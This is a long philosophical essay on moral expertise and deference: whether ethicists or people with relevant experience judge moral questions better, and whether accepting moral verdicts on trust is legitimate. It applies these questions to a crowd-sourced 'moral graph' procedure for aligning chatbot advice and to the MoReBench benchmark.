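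Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and lay people on five framing effects. In one story, Carl can divert a shark from five swimmers by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants read either that the noise would save the swimmers or that it would lead to the fisherman's death. Across the five stories, framing influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

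The philosophers seemed to do better on the shark story, where the wording significantly affected only lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann consider this a genuine advantage. I would be cautious, because they acknowledge that the lay result would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of effects they tested, though one of them would still bet on it replicating. In the gains-and-losses problem, the most famous of the five, the wording clearly influenced philosophers too. Horvath later called this kind of intuitive expertise "largely a myth" in a survey of the field, *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (2022).

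### Consistency and truth

These studies measure whether people give the same answer to the same question, not whether the answer is right. In the disease problem, a person who always chose the gamble would be perfectly consistent but might always be wrong. Suppose one of the two options is correct regardless of wording. If it is the gamble, philosophers were right 56% of the time, averaged over the two wordings, and other academics 63%. If it is the safe program, philosophers were right 44% of the time and the others 37%. These results therefore can't show which group judged better unless we first decide which option is correct.

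Inconsistency is more informative because it limits how accurate the answers can be. Neither group can have done very well unless both options are equally acceptable or the two wordings mean different things. Some psychologists suggest that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts would be less likely to misread a problem they know. They add that if misreading explained the effect, it should have been just as strong when people met the wording in their second scenario, but it was not.

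None of this refutes Singer, who was writing about conclusions that people reach after gathering information and thinking at length. A minute and a half with a trolley problem tests that poorly. Horvath himself thinks that philosophers should always argue for their judgments about cases instead of relying on intuition, and ethicists may well be better at that. But an MGE participant reads a short, persuasive story and clicks an answer, which is much closer to what these experiments tested. There is little reason to expect ethicists to resist the wording of GPT-4's stories better than other people do. A developer who wants to benefit from ethicists' training would do better to have a few of them spend a week on the contested arrows than to add them to the participant pool.

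### How ethicists behave

Broad compared learning to act rightly from ethical theory with learning to play golf from the mathematics of a ball's flight. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested a similar idea in a 2014 study. They surveyed several hundred American professors about matters such as voting, calling their mothers, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against what the professors actually did. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than other professors on any of the issues.

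MGE collects judgments, so the ethicists' beliefs are of more interest here than their behavior. About 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. But ethicists were not detectably less likely to report having eaten such meat at their last evening meal. I think they probably meant what they said but found it hard to live by, as people often do with inconvenient beliefs, though their answers could also have been insincere.

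The gap between 60% and 19% means that giving ethicists more weight could change a moral graph considerably. On Singer's view, we should expect such a gap if studying the question improves people's answers. But we would also see it if philosophy attracted people who already sympathized with animals, or if students picked up their teachers' opinions, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the survey.

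### Explaining what a view costs

In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) proposes a role for ethicists that does not depend on their verdicts being right. He distinguishes strong moral experts from weak ones. A strong moral expert knows, or at least reliably believes, the correct moral position and can infer what follows from it. A weak moral expert knows several positions that might be correct and can infer what follows from each. The difference is like that between a sound argument, whose premises must be true, and a valid one, whose premises may be false.

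Mintz-Woo argues that philosophers' training helps them work out what a position implies, including implications that its supporters would not have noticed. He sees no reason to think that philosophers are more likely than political scientists or literary critics to hold the correct position, and he adds that even if they were, there would be no generally reliable way to tell. But philosophers can tell people what each view would commit them to, and people can then decide for themselves whether to accept those commitments.

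Mintz-Woo also disagrees with Singer about whether having time to think is part of expertise. If two people reach the same conclusion from the same premises, the slower one is not more of an expert. A chess master needs less time than a beginner. Mintz-Woo thinks Singer has confused something that helps people acquire expertise with expertise itself. This is a fair point about definitions, but time still matters to a developer, who cares how good the final judgment is and can pay for more hours.

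In MGE, an ethicist in this role would add information to the cards and leave the verdicts to the participants. The card for "Igniting Curiosity" might include a note that a parent who followed it consistently would sometimes let a child fall behind in mathematics. Some participants would change their minds, and others would decide that the curiosity was worth that risk. I think this is the most useful thing ethicists could do for the procedure, and it would partly correct for stories that GPT-4 writes to make every change look like a gain. But it would give ethicists more influence than it first appears, because a view has many implications, and whoever picks the three that participants read can do a lot to make it look attractive or foolish.

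### Ethicists as authors of a benchmark

AI researchers have already given ethicists a role between these two. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by researchers at Scale AI, the University of Washington and elsewhere, scores how language models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas. To write the scoring criteria, the team recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. About 64% had a doctorate, 74% were men, and just over half were from the United States.

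For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, such as whether the model identifies a particular consideration or explains how two considerations bear on each other. The expert weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list and could add to it or edit it. Another language model uses the resulting 23,018 criteria to grade a model's reasoning. The best of the 14 models in the main comparison met only 65% of the criteria about integrating different considerations logically.

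The team wanted to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion, which is close to Mintz-Woo's idea of weak expertise. To check this, they had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 on average. This is good evidence against a consistent bias across the benchmark, but weaker evidence about any single dilemma, since opposite biases in the criteria for different dilemmas would cancel out in the averages.

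The weights also involve moral judgment. An expert who gives a patient's autonomy +3 and the family's distress +1 has judged that autonomy matters more in that dilemma, even without stating a conclusion. A second expert with similar training might not notice a problem with those weights. The team did not ask nurses, parents or a random sample of the public to write criteria for the same dilemmas, so the benchmark provides no evidence that ethicists write better ones.

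## The case for giving people with relevant experience more weight

Nurses and parents may know less moral philosophy than the ethicists who write benchmarks, but many of them have had to make the decisions that ethicists write about. A parent who has fought over homework every evening for a year has seen what each kind of response leads to. On one view, having faced a situation makes someone a better judge of it, so a developer should give such people's verdicts more weight. Klingefjord and colleagues have some sympathy with this view. They say MGE often brings the values of people with relevant experience to the top, even though nobody selects those people in advance.

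### Relying on people who notice more

In "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), the philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who lived for two years in a cooperative house that admitted new members only by unanimous vote. Women in the house had rejected several men they considered sexist. Peter was firmly against sexism and racism but bad at spotting them. In the passage Hills quotes, he could pick out egregious cases, and sometimes subtler ones after someone explained them. At other times he could not see what the women had noticed, or why it was evidence of sexism. He thought it would be irresponsible just to trust them, so he moved out. Jones thinks he should have accepted their judgment.

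Wiland (1999), in a review of the paper, doubts that Peter would have been borrowing a moral judgment. Perhaps the women only needed to tell him that a candidate treated men and women differently, and he could have supplied the principle that this is usually wrong. Jones (1999) replies that almost all our norms for dealing with each other depend on gender, so the principle would not help him. This seems right, because Peter would still need to know which differences matter. A man who shakes hands with men and kisses women on the cheek treats them differently, and so does a man who interrupts only women.

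Wiland also argues that moral advice is more important than moral testimony, because morality is about what to do. Jones replies that an adviser usually has to know a lot about the other person, so advice mainly suits people who are close. Strangers can still give each other testimony, as long as the trust is justified. Participants in MGE know nothing about the parent or the frightened girl who will use the chatbot. By Jones's standard they can give testimony, which the chatbot then turns into advice.

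Peter is a difficult case for MGE because the method needs people to recognize values they could not have written, and he sometimes misses the point even after an explanation. If most participants were like him on some question, they would outvote the few who noticed more, and the graph would lack an arrow or have one pointing the wrong way. Jones's argument therefore gives a developer a reason to give some verdicts more weight. But the reason is that some people notice more, and having had a relevant experience is at best a sign that someone does.

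### What experience teaches

The women probably noticed more because they had experienced sexism before. Standpoint epistemology, which grew out of Marxist and feminist theory, generalizes this idea. Its supporters hold that people's social position affects what they can know, and that disadvantaged people may know some things better than others do.

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, gives the example of a contractor redesigning a city block for people with physical disabilities. Someone who has a disability is probably better placed to say what needs to change, even though the contractor may be the official expert. Toole thinks disadvantaged people tend to have more evidence about their situation, a stronger motive to understand it, and better habits of attention. They don't always have these advantages, since people can also absorb the ideas that justify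 their own mistreatment.

Toole distinguishes these advantages from a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of how the situation works. People achieve a standpoint together, through what feminists call consciousness-raising, which Toole compares to the training that makes someone an expert. Experience alone isn't enough to reach a standpoint, and it isn't strictly necessary, because outsiders can go through consciousness-raising too. The trial offered nothing similar, because each participant talked alone with a chatbot for a few minutes.

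Some knowledge may be harder for outsiders to acquire. In *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Vanello (2025) observes that even a well-informed historian's account of the Holocaust cannot simply replace a survivor's testimony. Vanello explains that survivors understand what it is like to make sense of their own lives as the lives of people who suffered that wrong. The pain of doing so, on this account, is part of what makes the wrong so bad, so survivors understand something about the wrong itself as well as about their feelings. Vanello does not claim that survivors have an overall advantage over everyone else.

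Woollard (2020), in *Mother knows best*, makes the related argument that pregnancy gives people knowledge that matters to the ethics of abortion, and that those who have never been pregnant face significant barriers to getting it. This bears directly on the trial's abortion scenario, but the trial's researchers looked for a different group, people who had had or considered an abortion. Someone who has been pregnant but never considered an abortion would not count, despite having the experience Woollard describes. Someone who considered an abortion because of a late period would count even if they had never been pregnant.

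Toole's reasons also apply to the parents of a 10-year-old who won't do his homework, although most standpoint theorists write about oppression, which this case doesn't involve. The parents have more evidence about their son than a stranger does, and more cause to think about it.

### The rise of "Informed Autonomy"

Other ways of bringing expertise into a public process require someone to choose the experts in advance, for example by inviting them or weighting participants by their credentials. Klingefjord and colleagues object that this prevents the process from recognizing new expertise. A woman who had an abortion at 19 has no formal credential for that experience, but in MGE she can contribute a value that other people can judge wiser than theirs.

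To see whether this happens, the researchers looked at the abortion scenario and used "unique relevant life experience" as a proxy for expertise. With a language model, they identified 60 conversations in which the participant explicitly mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants articulated 20 distinct values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. The researchers then tracked its position as they included verdicts from more participants. It rose to the top when they ranked values by PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, which passes support along chains of arrows, but it slipped slightly when they ranked values by direct votes.

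We would expect the PageRank result if experienced people had wiser values and others could recognize them. But that result is about one value in one scenario, while the paper's abstract says that MGE "often" brings expert values to the top. The paper does not track the other 19 values. If all 20 are among the 85 values in the final graph, they make up almost a quarter of it, and probably much more of the part about abortion, so one of them could easily have reached the top by luck.

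It is also unclear how distinctive "Informed Autonomy" is of the experienced group. It came up in about 22% of their conversations, but Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how common it was among everyone else who answered the abortion question. If it was equally common among them, its rise would have nothing to do with experience. The researchers also identified the "expert value" by counting which value experienced people articulated most often, a method they reject for the public as a whole.

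The study treats experience as expertise without testing whether the 60 people judged any better than the rest. The abstract describes them as women who have solicited abortion advice, and a figure caption describes them as women who had considered an abortion, but the prompt included no question about advice or the participant's sex. People who had asked for advice would be especially useful because they know what it is like to receive it, and the chatbot's job here is to give advice. The group also excludes anyone who had the experience but chose not to tell a chatbot about it.

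The parenting scenario would allow a better test. Parents are easy to find, and the researchers could compare all of their values with all those of people without children. It is harder to say who the experts would be in the third scenario, because a rioter would count as having unique life experience of the weapons used on January 6th.

### An experienced participant whose value lost

In the published transcript, the participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card says she was already a Christian during her pregnancy scare at college and "would have gotten an abortion". She says she has since matured in her faith and no longer considers herself pro-choice.

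She plausibly meets the researchers' criterion, because someone who says she would have had an abortion has presumably considered one. The paper does not say whether she was among the 60. If she was, then "Religious Adherence" is a value articulated by an experienced person, just as "Informed Autonomy" is. Yet it lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth". The paper presents her case as evidence that MGE weakens ideology, since the language model had rated her opening message the most ideological answer to the abortion question. So whether the paper treats an experienced person's value as expertise or ideology depends on whether that value wins.

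Her story is also more like Taylor's examples than the astronomy story is. She has held both views, remembers why she held the first, and can say what changed her mind. The designers hope to use real stories eventually, and hers was a real story of a woman who moved towards religious adherence and believes she has grown. She may be wrong about that. Other women have surely moved away from religious adherence and feel just as confident that they have grown.

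Her case is harder to set aside because few participants can have been closer to the position of the Christian girl in the question than a Christian who was once ready to have an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" is the most common value among participants who have considered an abortion, but a different value might be most common among Christians who have considered one. Whoever defines the relevant experience can therefore change which value looks like the expert one, even if nobody names any experts.

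### When experienced people disagree

Experience does not reliably push people towards one side of a moral dispute. In a later paper, Woollard argues that pregnancy can give privileged access to knowledge about a fetus's moral value. One woman might come away from a pregnancy more certain that a fetus matters, another more certain that nobody should have to go through one unwillingly, and both might have learned something true.

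In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams defend a strong duty to believe marginalized people about their own experience. In their main example, a non-binary person tells a restaurant owner that a mermaid on the all-gender bathroom sign is harmful. They argue that the owner should believe this and take the sign down, even without an explanation, unless there is good reason not to. But if equally trustworthy people from the same group contradict each other, the owner has no duty to defer to any one of them, and it may be best to suspend belief and investigate further. Pearlman and Williams also warn against "deferring" to the one member of a group who already agrees with you.

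By this standard, a developer has no duty to defer to "Informed Autonomy", because 22% is far from a consensus. The 20 values may not all conflict, since some could suit different moments in the same conversation. A developer could check this by asking the 60 people to compare each other's cards and seeing whether they agree more among themselves than with everyone else.

Pearlman and Williams suggest that some members of a group dissent because they have internalized their own oppression. A supporter of abortion rights could say this about the woman in the transcript, and an opponent could find a similar explanation for "Informed Autonomy". In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole accept that such explanations are sometimes correct but advise caution. They point out that a marginalized person who challenges a progressive consensus may have noticed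 a mistake in it, and that routinely dismissing such people protects the consensus from criticism.

### Táíwò on who is in the room

Experts by experience may be unrepresentative even when they all agree. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò describes a journalist, Helen, who offered to hand him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is a philosophy professor whose parents came to the United States as skilled workers, and he did not grow up in the kind of poor, segregated neighborhood Helen had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably would not have been on the phone together. People often reach influential positions because their lives differ from those of the people they are then asked to speak for. Deferring to them can give a group's most advantaged members control of its agenda, which Táíwò calls elite capture.

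Táíwò grants that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than the others in the room. But he thinks people who defer expect too much of suffering, which can damage judgment as well as improve it ("Oppression is not a prep school"). He also thinks deference lets them avoid responsibility.

MGE partly escapes this criticism, because it gives nobody extra votes for their identity or history. But its participants were also a selected group. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and did not match them to the population by religion, income or experience of abortion. The 60 also had to pick the abortion scenario and then tell a chatbot about something many people keep private. The most common value among them may not be the most common among women who have considered an abortion.

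Pearlman and Williams reply to Táíwò that the duty they defend covers only what people say about their own experience, so a well-off Black colleague can be right about racism at work without speaking for all Black people. They add that listeners should seek out members of the group who are missing from the conversation. This advice is sensible, but it concedes much of his point, because a listener who follows it no longer treats believing whoever happens to be present as enough. Their answer on trauma is more convincing. If a traumatic past were enough to discredit someone, nobody could rely on refugees' accounts of war, and privilege can distort judgment too.

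Chamberlain (2024) argues in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* that even philosophers should defer to marginalized people about their experiences and begin discussions with them from a position of trust, although philosophers might claim an exemption because their work requires a critical stance.

Tilton and Toole prefer a middle course, in which listeners give such testimony "special weight" but keep inquiring. They worry that people who habitually defer never learn to recognize similar cases themselves. They also object to telling men to stay out of the abortion debate, and cite Grandfathers for Yes, a group of older men who campaigned to end Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion. The example shows that men can campaign effectively, but not necessarily that they are good judges of the issue. Special weight is also hard to turn into a number. Tilton and Toole want listeners who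 hear a surprising claim to ask why the person believes it, and a developer who simply counted an experienced participant's verdict twice would skip that step.

Táíwò's example of a better approach is Flint, Michigan, where residents noticed in 2014 that their tap water was discolored and smelled alarming. State officials, who had 50 trained scientists, insisted it was safe. Residents found scientists willing to work with them, handed out sampling kits to their neighbors, and helped prove the official report fraudulent. Laboratory tests confirmed the problem that residents had noticed from experience. Advice about abortion can't be tested in a laboratory, but a developer could show draft responses to women who have faced the decision, including those who now regret what they chose, and ask which would have helped and what the others overlooked.

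## The case against accepting moral verdicts on trust

Many philosophers think that accepting other people's moral verdicts on trust is a poor way to form a moral belief, however reliable the judges are. This objection would apply even if a developer found people, whether ethicists or women who have faced the decision, who were clearly better than most at telling which values are wiser.

### Directions to a boxing match

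Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony: Once More with Feeling*, describes someone on holiday who has tickets to a boxing match but doesn't know the way to the stadium. A friend says it is on 21st Street, and the holidaymaker trusts these directions and sets off. Before they part, the friend adds that watching boxing is morally wrong. The holidaymaker believes this purely because the friend said so, and goes back to the hotel.

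The first belief seems fine and the second seems odd. It would seem at least as odd if a stranger had said it, although people follow strangers' directions all the time. Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry between moral and non-moral testimony. Pessimists think it shows that pure moral deference is defective, while optimists think such deference can be in order. (McGrath has also used the asymmetry to question whether there are moral facts to know.)

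People often use a moral claim as evidence about the facts, so the example needs some care. Fletcher imagines two people who agree that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, one of whom is an expert on animal pain. When the expert says that eating fish is wrong, the other can infer that fish feel pain and draw the moral conclusion on their own. A clearer case of accepting a moral verdict on trust is someone who knows all the relevant facts about the death penalty, has thought about them carefully and finds it permissible, but then decides it is wrong only because somebody says so.

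Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, doubts that the difficulty of knowing whom to trust about morality fully explains why moral deference seems wrong, because it can seem wrong to defer even to oneself. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his values and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, simply readopting that belief seems problematic, even if he has no particular reason to distrust his former self. Hills adds that general doubts about moral reliability apply to one's own judgment too, so they can't explain why people think it important to make up their own minds.

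### Believing without understanding

Hills argues that moral deference seems odd because it does not provide understanding. Someone who learns from a friend that eating meat is wrong may come to know it, but will not grasp why. They could not explain it to anyone else or work out whether eating oysters is also wrong. This kind of understanding is more like a skill than a piece of information, so people usually have to acquire it by practice.

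Hills argues that understanding matters mainly because it helps people judge other cases correctly and lets them act for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills considers a third, who gives the right change only because someone else said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well but is not responding to whatever makes honesty right, so on Hills's view the action is right but not morally worthy.

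Hills still accepts that some people would do better to defer to someone who can tell them what to do. Similarly, someone who can't stop after one glass of wine would be unwise to try to copy a temperate person who does.

If the problem with taking moral verdicts on trust is a lack of understanding, it is hard to explain why people are comfortable relying on gut feelings. Most people cannot say why pushing someone in front of a trolley seems worse than flipping a switch, yet few philosophers object when they rely on that intuition. Fileva (2022) argues in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that, on this account, relying on one's own unexplained intuition should seem as bad as relying on a friend's judgment.

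Howell's examples also suggest that being unable to explain a moral verdict isn't what makes deference troubling. Ursula reliably does the right thing, has the right feelings and gives good advice. She is bad at explaining any of it and leaves the theory to others, but she still seems admirable. Sam has written one dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it, and asks an app which view is true. He can explain and defend whichever answer it gives, but something still seems wrong with how he got it.

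These cases suggest that a lack of understanding does not fully explain the asymmetry. It may still be a drawback of deferring, since someone who has only been told the answer may have neither Ursula's feel for situations nor Sam's command of the arguments.

### Knowledge that people may not use

According to Fletcher, a 2007 paper by Robert Hopkins distinguishes two kinds of pessimism about moral testimony. The first holds that moral testimony does not make moral knowledge available. The second holds that it can, but that using that knowledge is unacceptable. Hopkins considers the second kind stronger, though he leaves open whether pessimism is correct. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* describes the norm he has in mind as the claim that morality requires people to grasp for themselves why a moral claim is true.

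There is a good case against the epistemic kind of pessimism about moral testimony. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that all the major theories of how testimony justifies beliefs support treating moral and non-moral testimony alike.

An example of Fileva's makes it seem less strange that someone could have knowledge and not be allowed to use it. A journal asks two people to review a manuscript, and one of them knows the other is a better judge. She would probably be right more often if she copied the other's verdict, but she shouldn't, presumably because the journal wanted two opinions.

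However, the reviewer got her task from an editor, whereas it is less clear where the moral norm comes from or why it should take priority when mistakes are serious. Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, press this point with a story about Gillian, who is shipwrecked on an island at war. She can escape an islander safely only by shooting him with a harpoon gun, but he may mean her no harm, and she has no time to think. She could use a device that shows her what a moral expert believes about each situation she faces, or take a pill that speeds up her own reasoning. Pessimists would apparently have to recommend the pill, even though in the story the expert is more likely to be right.

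Reisner and Van Weelden allow that there may always be *some* reason not to defer, though other reasons can outweigh it. They find this weaker view plausible but not very interesting. A developer might find it more interesting, because they would need to know how strong the reason is and whether it applies to companies.

### Thinking for oneself

According to Fileva, Julia Driver argues that moral deference conflicts with autonomy. The idea has roots in Kant, who held that people must give the moral law to themselves. A person who lets someone else decide what is right seems to have given up a judgment they should have made themselves.

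Howell replies that people can freely choose to defer, and then freely choose whether to act on what they learn. Fileva calls this indirect autonomy, because the person still decides whom to trust. Patients exercise it when they trust a doctor about medicine, and few people object. Critics who appeal to autonomy therefore need to explain why morality requires more direct autonomy than other subjects do.

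Autonomy does seem to explain the most extreme cases. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes Maria, who has no confidence in herself and starts letting her husband make all her moral decisions. This is disturbing, but Sliwa points out that it would be just as disturbing if he decided what she wore and ate. The trouble is that Maria has given up making decisions, which someone who asks a friend one hard question has not done.

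### Google Morals

Howell starts with an imaginary app, Google Morals, which answers moral questions as easily as a map gives directions. Gary does not trust his moral intuitions and has no patience for ethical theory, so he looks up every moral question and follows the app's answer. Even if the app is reliable and Gary knows it, he seems to lack something.

Howell thinks the defect is in Gary's character, not in his action. If someone can learn a moral truth by deferring, and could not otherwise learn it without a substantial burden, it may almost always be right to defer. But a generous person notices when giving is called for, wants to give, and feels good about it afterwards. Giving because the app told him to reflects Gary's wish to do right, which is a virtue, but not generosity. His new belief also may not fit with his other beliefs and feelings.

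Hills objects that moral beliefs can be isolated from feelings in this way however people form them. Someone may "just see" that helping the needy is right without caring much about it. Believing a reliable person might also be a first step towards virtue, with the right feelings coming later. This seems plausible, since most people started by believing their parents.

Howell also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. Relying on someone who knows more about the facts seems unproblematic. Asking a priest to apply values one already holds is somewhat more troubling, for example when one's parents ask whether they were good parents and honesty conflicts with respect. Adopting a new value because the priest endorses it is the most troubling. This ranking is useful for judging chatbots, because a user can defer to one in all three ways in a single conversation.

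### Asking a friend

Sliwa argues that moral deference is much more ordinary than these examples suggest. A couple planning their wedding wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. A girl cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. Asking someone whose judgment they trust, as the couple and the girl do, doesn't seem odd.

The couple and the girl have good reasons to ask someone else. The couple would benefit from one of the answers, which could bias their judgment, and the girl may be too kind to her friends. Other people may also be better at noticing a particular kind of wrong, as the women were in Jones's story about Peter. Thinking about the answer afterwards could even make things worse, because a couple who want an expensive wedding might talk themselves out of good advice.

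Sliwa then offers other explanations for the cases that do seem odd. If a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child, it is disturbing that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, he should phone. Asking a friend whether it is wrong to eat meat is a problem because the question is controversial, and another equally sensible friend might have given the opposite answer. Similarly, the owner of a disputed Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by picking one expert to believe.

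Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, replies that the people in Sliwa's examples want facts, reassurance or someone to talk to, and then decide for themselves. This is true of a lot of advice. But Sliwa can reply that the couple may know exactly how both families would react and still be unsure whether the request is fair. Accepting their friend's answer on trust hardly seems like a moral failing in that case.

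The point about controversy is a problem for MGE because the trial deliberately used disputed questions. An arrow in the moral graph depends less on who was asked than one friend's opinion does, because it needs a majority. A strong majority would probably reappear in another sample of Americans, but it can still be wrong.

### The people who bear the risk

David Enoch makes a stronger case for deference, based on the consequences for other people when someone insists on using their own judgment. In an example that Dowding quotes, Enoch's narrator tends to support Israel's wars when they break out, then feels ashamed within a few weeks. A colleague, Alon, sees what is wrong with each war from the start. A new war seems justified to the narrator but not to Alon, who has no extra information, and the narrator must cast the deciding vote on funding it.

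Enoch thinks the narrator should vote as Alon advises, because doing otherwise would expose people to a greater risk of being wronged than necessary. In *Moral Deference*, Enoch argues more generally that people have a duty to minimize their risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal, and that deferring to a better judge can therefore be required and even admirable.

Dowding objects that the evidence for Alon's superiority is that the narrator always ends up agreeing with him. On this reading, the narrator is predicting what he himself will think once the patriotic excitement has passed, and he trusts Alon's calmness rather than any superior moral knowledge. That may be right, but it makes no difference to the people who would suffer in the war, and little to a developer, who would presumably welcome calm judges.

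Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about moral deference, and he attributes this to the emotions that go with moral judgment. We want people to be upset by the cruelty of an act, and someone who has only heard that the act is wrong cannot be upset by its cruelty. Fileva doubts this explanation, because a person can judge, for good reasons, that a disaster in a distant country is terrible without feeling much, and we don't think they formed that judgment improperly.

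### Everyone's moral compass

Fileva thinks the usual accounts of what is wrong with moral deference fail because they consider only the person who defers and ignore the community. Fileva defends a presumption against moral deference, which a good enough reason, such as very high stakes, can override. The presumption exists, on this view, because Western societies by and large treat moral questions as everyone's responsibility. They leave physics to physicists because that is the best way to get physics right, but they expect almost every adult to form and contribute moral judgments, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. Fileva calls this collective moral governance.

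Fileva acknowledges that other societies, such as those that rely on religious authorities or revere their elders, divide this work differently, but sees some value in sharing it. An authority may turn out to be selfish, and even a wise one will not see everything. Dignity is also at stake. The butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgment for years, reflects that he cannot even claim to have made his own mistakes.

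This seems the most useful form of pessimism for thinking about MGE, because it concerns a practice rather than one person's state of mind. The procedure does rather well by this standard, since it consults 500 people and counts every verdict equally. But problems would arise if many users came to rely on the resulting chatbot for moral judgments. Some of them might take part in the next round of MGE and repeat the chatbot's judgments. Their verdicts would look like independent support for the old graph, even though they partly came from it.

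### Participants and the developer's staff

The objection to accepting moral verdicts on trust applies least to participants in MGE, because the story gives them reasons to consider. But a participant in a hurry might just accept the narrator's claim that life is better now, and so defer to a fictional person. A yes without an explanation doesn't show whether the participant considered the reasons or trusted the narrator.

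Reading the stories behind the vote counts is of limited help to a developer, because GPT-4 supplied the reasons in them, and those may not be the reasons that persuaded anyone. The developer could ask participants to write a sentence explaining their answers.

The government commissions that Dowding describes are a better model than a bare count. They advise on matters such as animal experiments and medical research, and they give evidence and arguments for their recommendations. Governments rarely accept all of the advice and remain responsible for what they do with it.

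### When a company or a model defers

Pessimists mostly worry about what deference does to the people who defer, and much of this worry does not apply to a company. Howell's concern about character has little force here, because a company has no feelings that could fail to match its beliefs. The frightened girl in the abortion scenario would be no better off if the company had acted for the right reasons but given her the same advice. Deferring might make individual employees worse moral thinkers, but it would be odd to give users worse advice to prevent this.

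But Hills also values understanding because it helps people get new cases right, and this reason applies to companies and models too. The verdict in favor of "Igniting Curiosity" does not settle the case of the child who is curious only about computer games. Someone who understood why curiosity mattered in the first case might see whether it matters in the second. A language model may have or lack the abilities on Hills's list whether or not it can understand anything, and a developer could test for them with cases that participants never saw.

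Enoch's argument is stronger when applied to a company. A person who refuses to defer puts others at extra risk but may at least gain some understanding or virtue. A company gains little of either, and its users bear the consequences of its mistakes. It may also have a commercial interest in some answers, which gives it the same reason to consult outsiders as the couple planning their wedding.

This is a good argument against a company relying only on its own judgment, but it does not show that the company should defer to the majority in MGE. It supports deferring to whichever source is most likely to be right, which might be ethicists, people with experience, or the majority corrected by staff who have read the cards. Enoch's narrator also knows how Alon's past judgments turned out and has to vote now, whereas a moral graph has no track record and a developer usually has time to examine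 the reasons.

Howell also considers whether the asymmetry arises because working out moral truths is everyone's job. Someone who defers would then not really be doing that job, like a surgeon who arrives with a textbook or a physicist who accepts a colleague's result without checking it. Howell replies that Gary never agreed to be a deep moral thinker and can say that he quits. The explanation fits companies better, because a company that offers moral advice to strangers has taken on that job. It can hardly answer criticism of the advice by saying that most participants approved of it.

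### The user's side of the conversation

The pessimists' concerns apply fully to users. Howell's ranking suggests that much depends on whose values the chatbot applies. If it helps the Christian girl think through what her own beliefs imply, it acts like the priest who helps with a conflict between honesty and respect. If it steers her towards "Faith-anchored personal growth" without saying so, she may adopt a new value and never notice. Telling her which value is shaping the response would at least let her object.

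Giving reasons should also help, though perhaps less than one would hope. In the 2025 experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice, the advice influenced people whether or not it came with a justification. A chatbot could also act more like Gillian's pill than her expert device, by asking what the user has overlooked and leaving the conclusion open. That would be a poor response in an emergency, but it would usually suit an argument about homework.

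The strongest argument for simply accepting an AI system's answer is that if the system is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's own reasoning will tend to make the result worse. Lange rejects this argument, partly because a system can miss something the user knows, and partly because it shows none of the hesitation that might reveal a human expert's doubts. Lange thinks users should normally defer strongly to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back when the question is outside the area where the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons the system probably did not consider.

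Lange has expert fields such as medical diagnosis in mind, but the conditions are easy to apply to moral advice. A parent asking about homework will nearly always know things about the child that the chatbot does not. The first condition is harder to satisfy, because validating a chatbot's moral advice would require a way to tell which answers were right.

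## Whether a non-expert can identify a better moral judge

Checking a person's moral judgment is hard for the same reason as checking a chatbot's. A developer who accepts that some people judge moral questions better than others, and that it would be fine to rely on them, still has to find these people. The obvious way is to see whose answers are right, which is what the developer wanted help with.

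### From Plato's doctor to the credentials problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias describes temperance as a "science of science", an ability to tell who knows something and who only thinks they do. Socrates asks whether someone with this ability could tell a real doctor from an impostor, and argues that they would also need to know medicine. The question is partly political, because Critias thinks people with this science should rule. According to a commentary on the dialogue, *The Argument from Benefit (169c3–175a8)*, their rule would produce a society of technocrats whose science is only about itself and ignores the common good.

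Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, applies the difficulty of identifying experts to morality. Unlike moral experts, non-experts need other people's moral advice, but they know too little to tell whether advice about a complex situation is correct, so they cannot tell whether the adviser is an expert. Cholbi thinks this credentials problem is insurmountable whether or not moral experts exist. He also thinks that true moral experts must be motivated by their own judgments, but this does not help a non-expert identify one, since fanatics live by their judgments too. If experts must also know the correct moral theory, as *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) proposes, non-experts cannot verify that knowledge either.

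### McGrath on forecasters and peers

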